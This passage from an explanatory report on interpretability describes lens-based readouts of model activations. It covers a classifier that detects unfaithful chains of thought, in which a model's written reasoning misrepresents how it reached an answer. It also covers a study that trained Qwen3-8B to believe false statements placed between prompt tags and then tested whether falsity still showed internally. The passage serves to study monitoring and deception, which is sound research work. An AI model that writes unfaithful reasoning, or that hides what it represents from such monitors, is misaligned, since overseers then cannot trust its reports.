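The experiment that trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its principles used longer lists of ethical words, one with 176 tokens and another with 63. It is hard to say where such a list should end. "Ethical" clearly belongs, but so could words like "careful", "policy" and "should", even though they have many other uses.

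A longer list removes more of the activation. In a model with activations of length 4,096, projecting out 176 independent random directions removes about 4.3% of a random activation's squared length, compared with 1.5% for 63. A fair control must therefore remove the same number of directions, or apply the same list to a model without the training, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the 176 tokens.

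Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, automated the choice. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and they wanted to detect when it misrepresents how the model reached that answer. For questions with both a faithful and an unfaithful chain of thought, they divided each chain into five parts. At every layer and for each part, they subtracted the average activation for the unfaithful chains from the average for the faithful ones. They then compared the resulting direction with the J-lens vectors of 2,048 candidate tokens and kept the few closest matches, which they call anchors. (The paper gives the number per layer and part as five in one place and eight in another.)

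A classifier used how well a new chain's activations matched the anchors, and how the match changed between layers and parts. Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.749 on Qwen3-4B and 0.737 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the best alternative on each model. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues reported the combination of measurements that scored highest. Their method also used many layers, while the competing probes used only one. Testing whether the words themselves help would require a comparison with random directions in place of the J-lens vectors.

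People still have plenty to do. Someone had to choose the 2,048 candidates, about 1.6% of Llama's vocabulary, and experts had labelled many of the chains as faithful or unfaithful. To explain the results, Wang and colleagues sorted 48 anchors by hand into context, explanation, checking and reporting. They put "claim" under explanation, "evidence" under checking and "statement" under reporting, but other people might sort them differently. On one dataset, the ten anchors that contributed most included "automatically", which has no obvious connection with faithful reasoning, so a reader can't tell from the token why it helps the classifier.

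### When a word is missing

A word's absence from the J-lens is harder to interpret than its presence. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. Claude correctly continued with "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the J-lens. When they instead asked Claude to name the next word's part of speech, words related to "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. Claude used the part of speech in both cases, so its absence from the first readout didn't mean Claude lacked that information.

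This is a serious problem when the missing word would be a warning sign, as Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* They wanted a model that would believe any statement they placed between two tags in its prompt, which could be useful for safety tests. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents that treated about a thousand false statements as true, with the relevant statement between the tags each time. The trained model often acted on new false statements too, but it might still have represented them as false.

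The researchers counted words about falsity among the J-lens's top ten tokens. Qwen's readouts mix English and Chinese, so their list had 15 English words and 35 Chinese ones, which they collected from the model's reasoning. Some of the words, such as "confusion" and "misunderstanding", can also occur in texts unrelated to false statements.

The top ten contained an average of 0.534 words from the list just after the original model had read a false statement, compared with 0.007 after a true one. For the trained model, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010. The drop after false statements could mean that the trained model no longer treated them as false. But training might instead have changed how the model represents falsity, so that a lens built for the original model could no longer detect it.

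Sutradhar and Roger tried to tell these explanations apart in three ways. First, they built a new lens for each trained model and got the same result. They then put a separate set of false statements in the prompt without the tags. The trained models averaged 0.31–0.34 falsity words, compared with at most 0.01 when the same statements were between the tags, so the lens could still detect falsity in these models. But the original model averaged 1.74 without the tags, so training had also weakened the signal outside them.

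Finally, they told the models twice that a false statement was wrong. The original model kept asserting it in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model in 47%. A version with further training, which rewarded it for acting on the statements without mentioning their source, kept asserting it in 55%. This last version gave up statements more easily when the readout contained more falsity words (a rank correlation of −0.37). The version without the further training showed no such link (0.03).

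Together, these checks make it less likely that the result comes from a poorly fitting lens, but the model could still represent falsity in a form that the lens or the word list misses. For example, the common phrase "made up" is two words, and neither is on the list.
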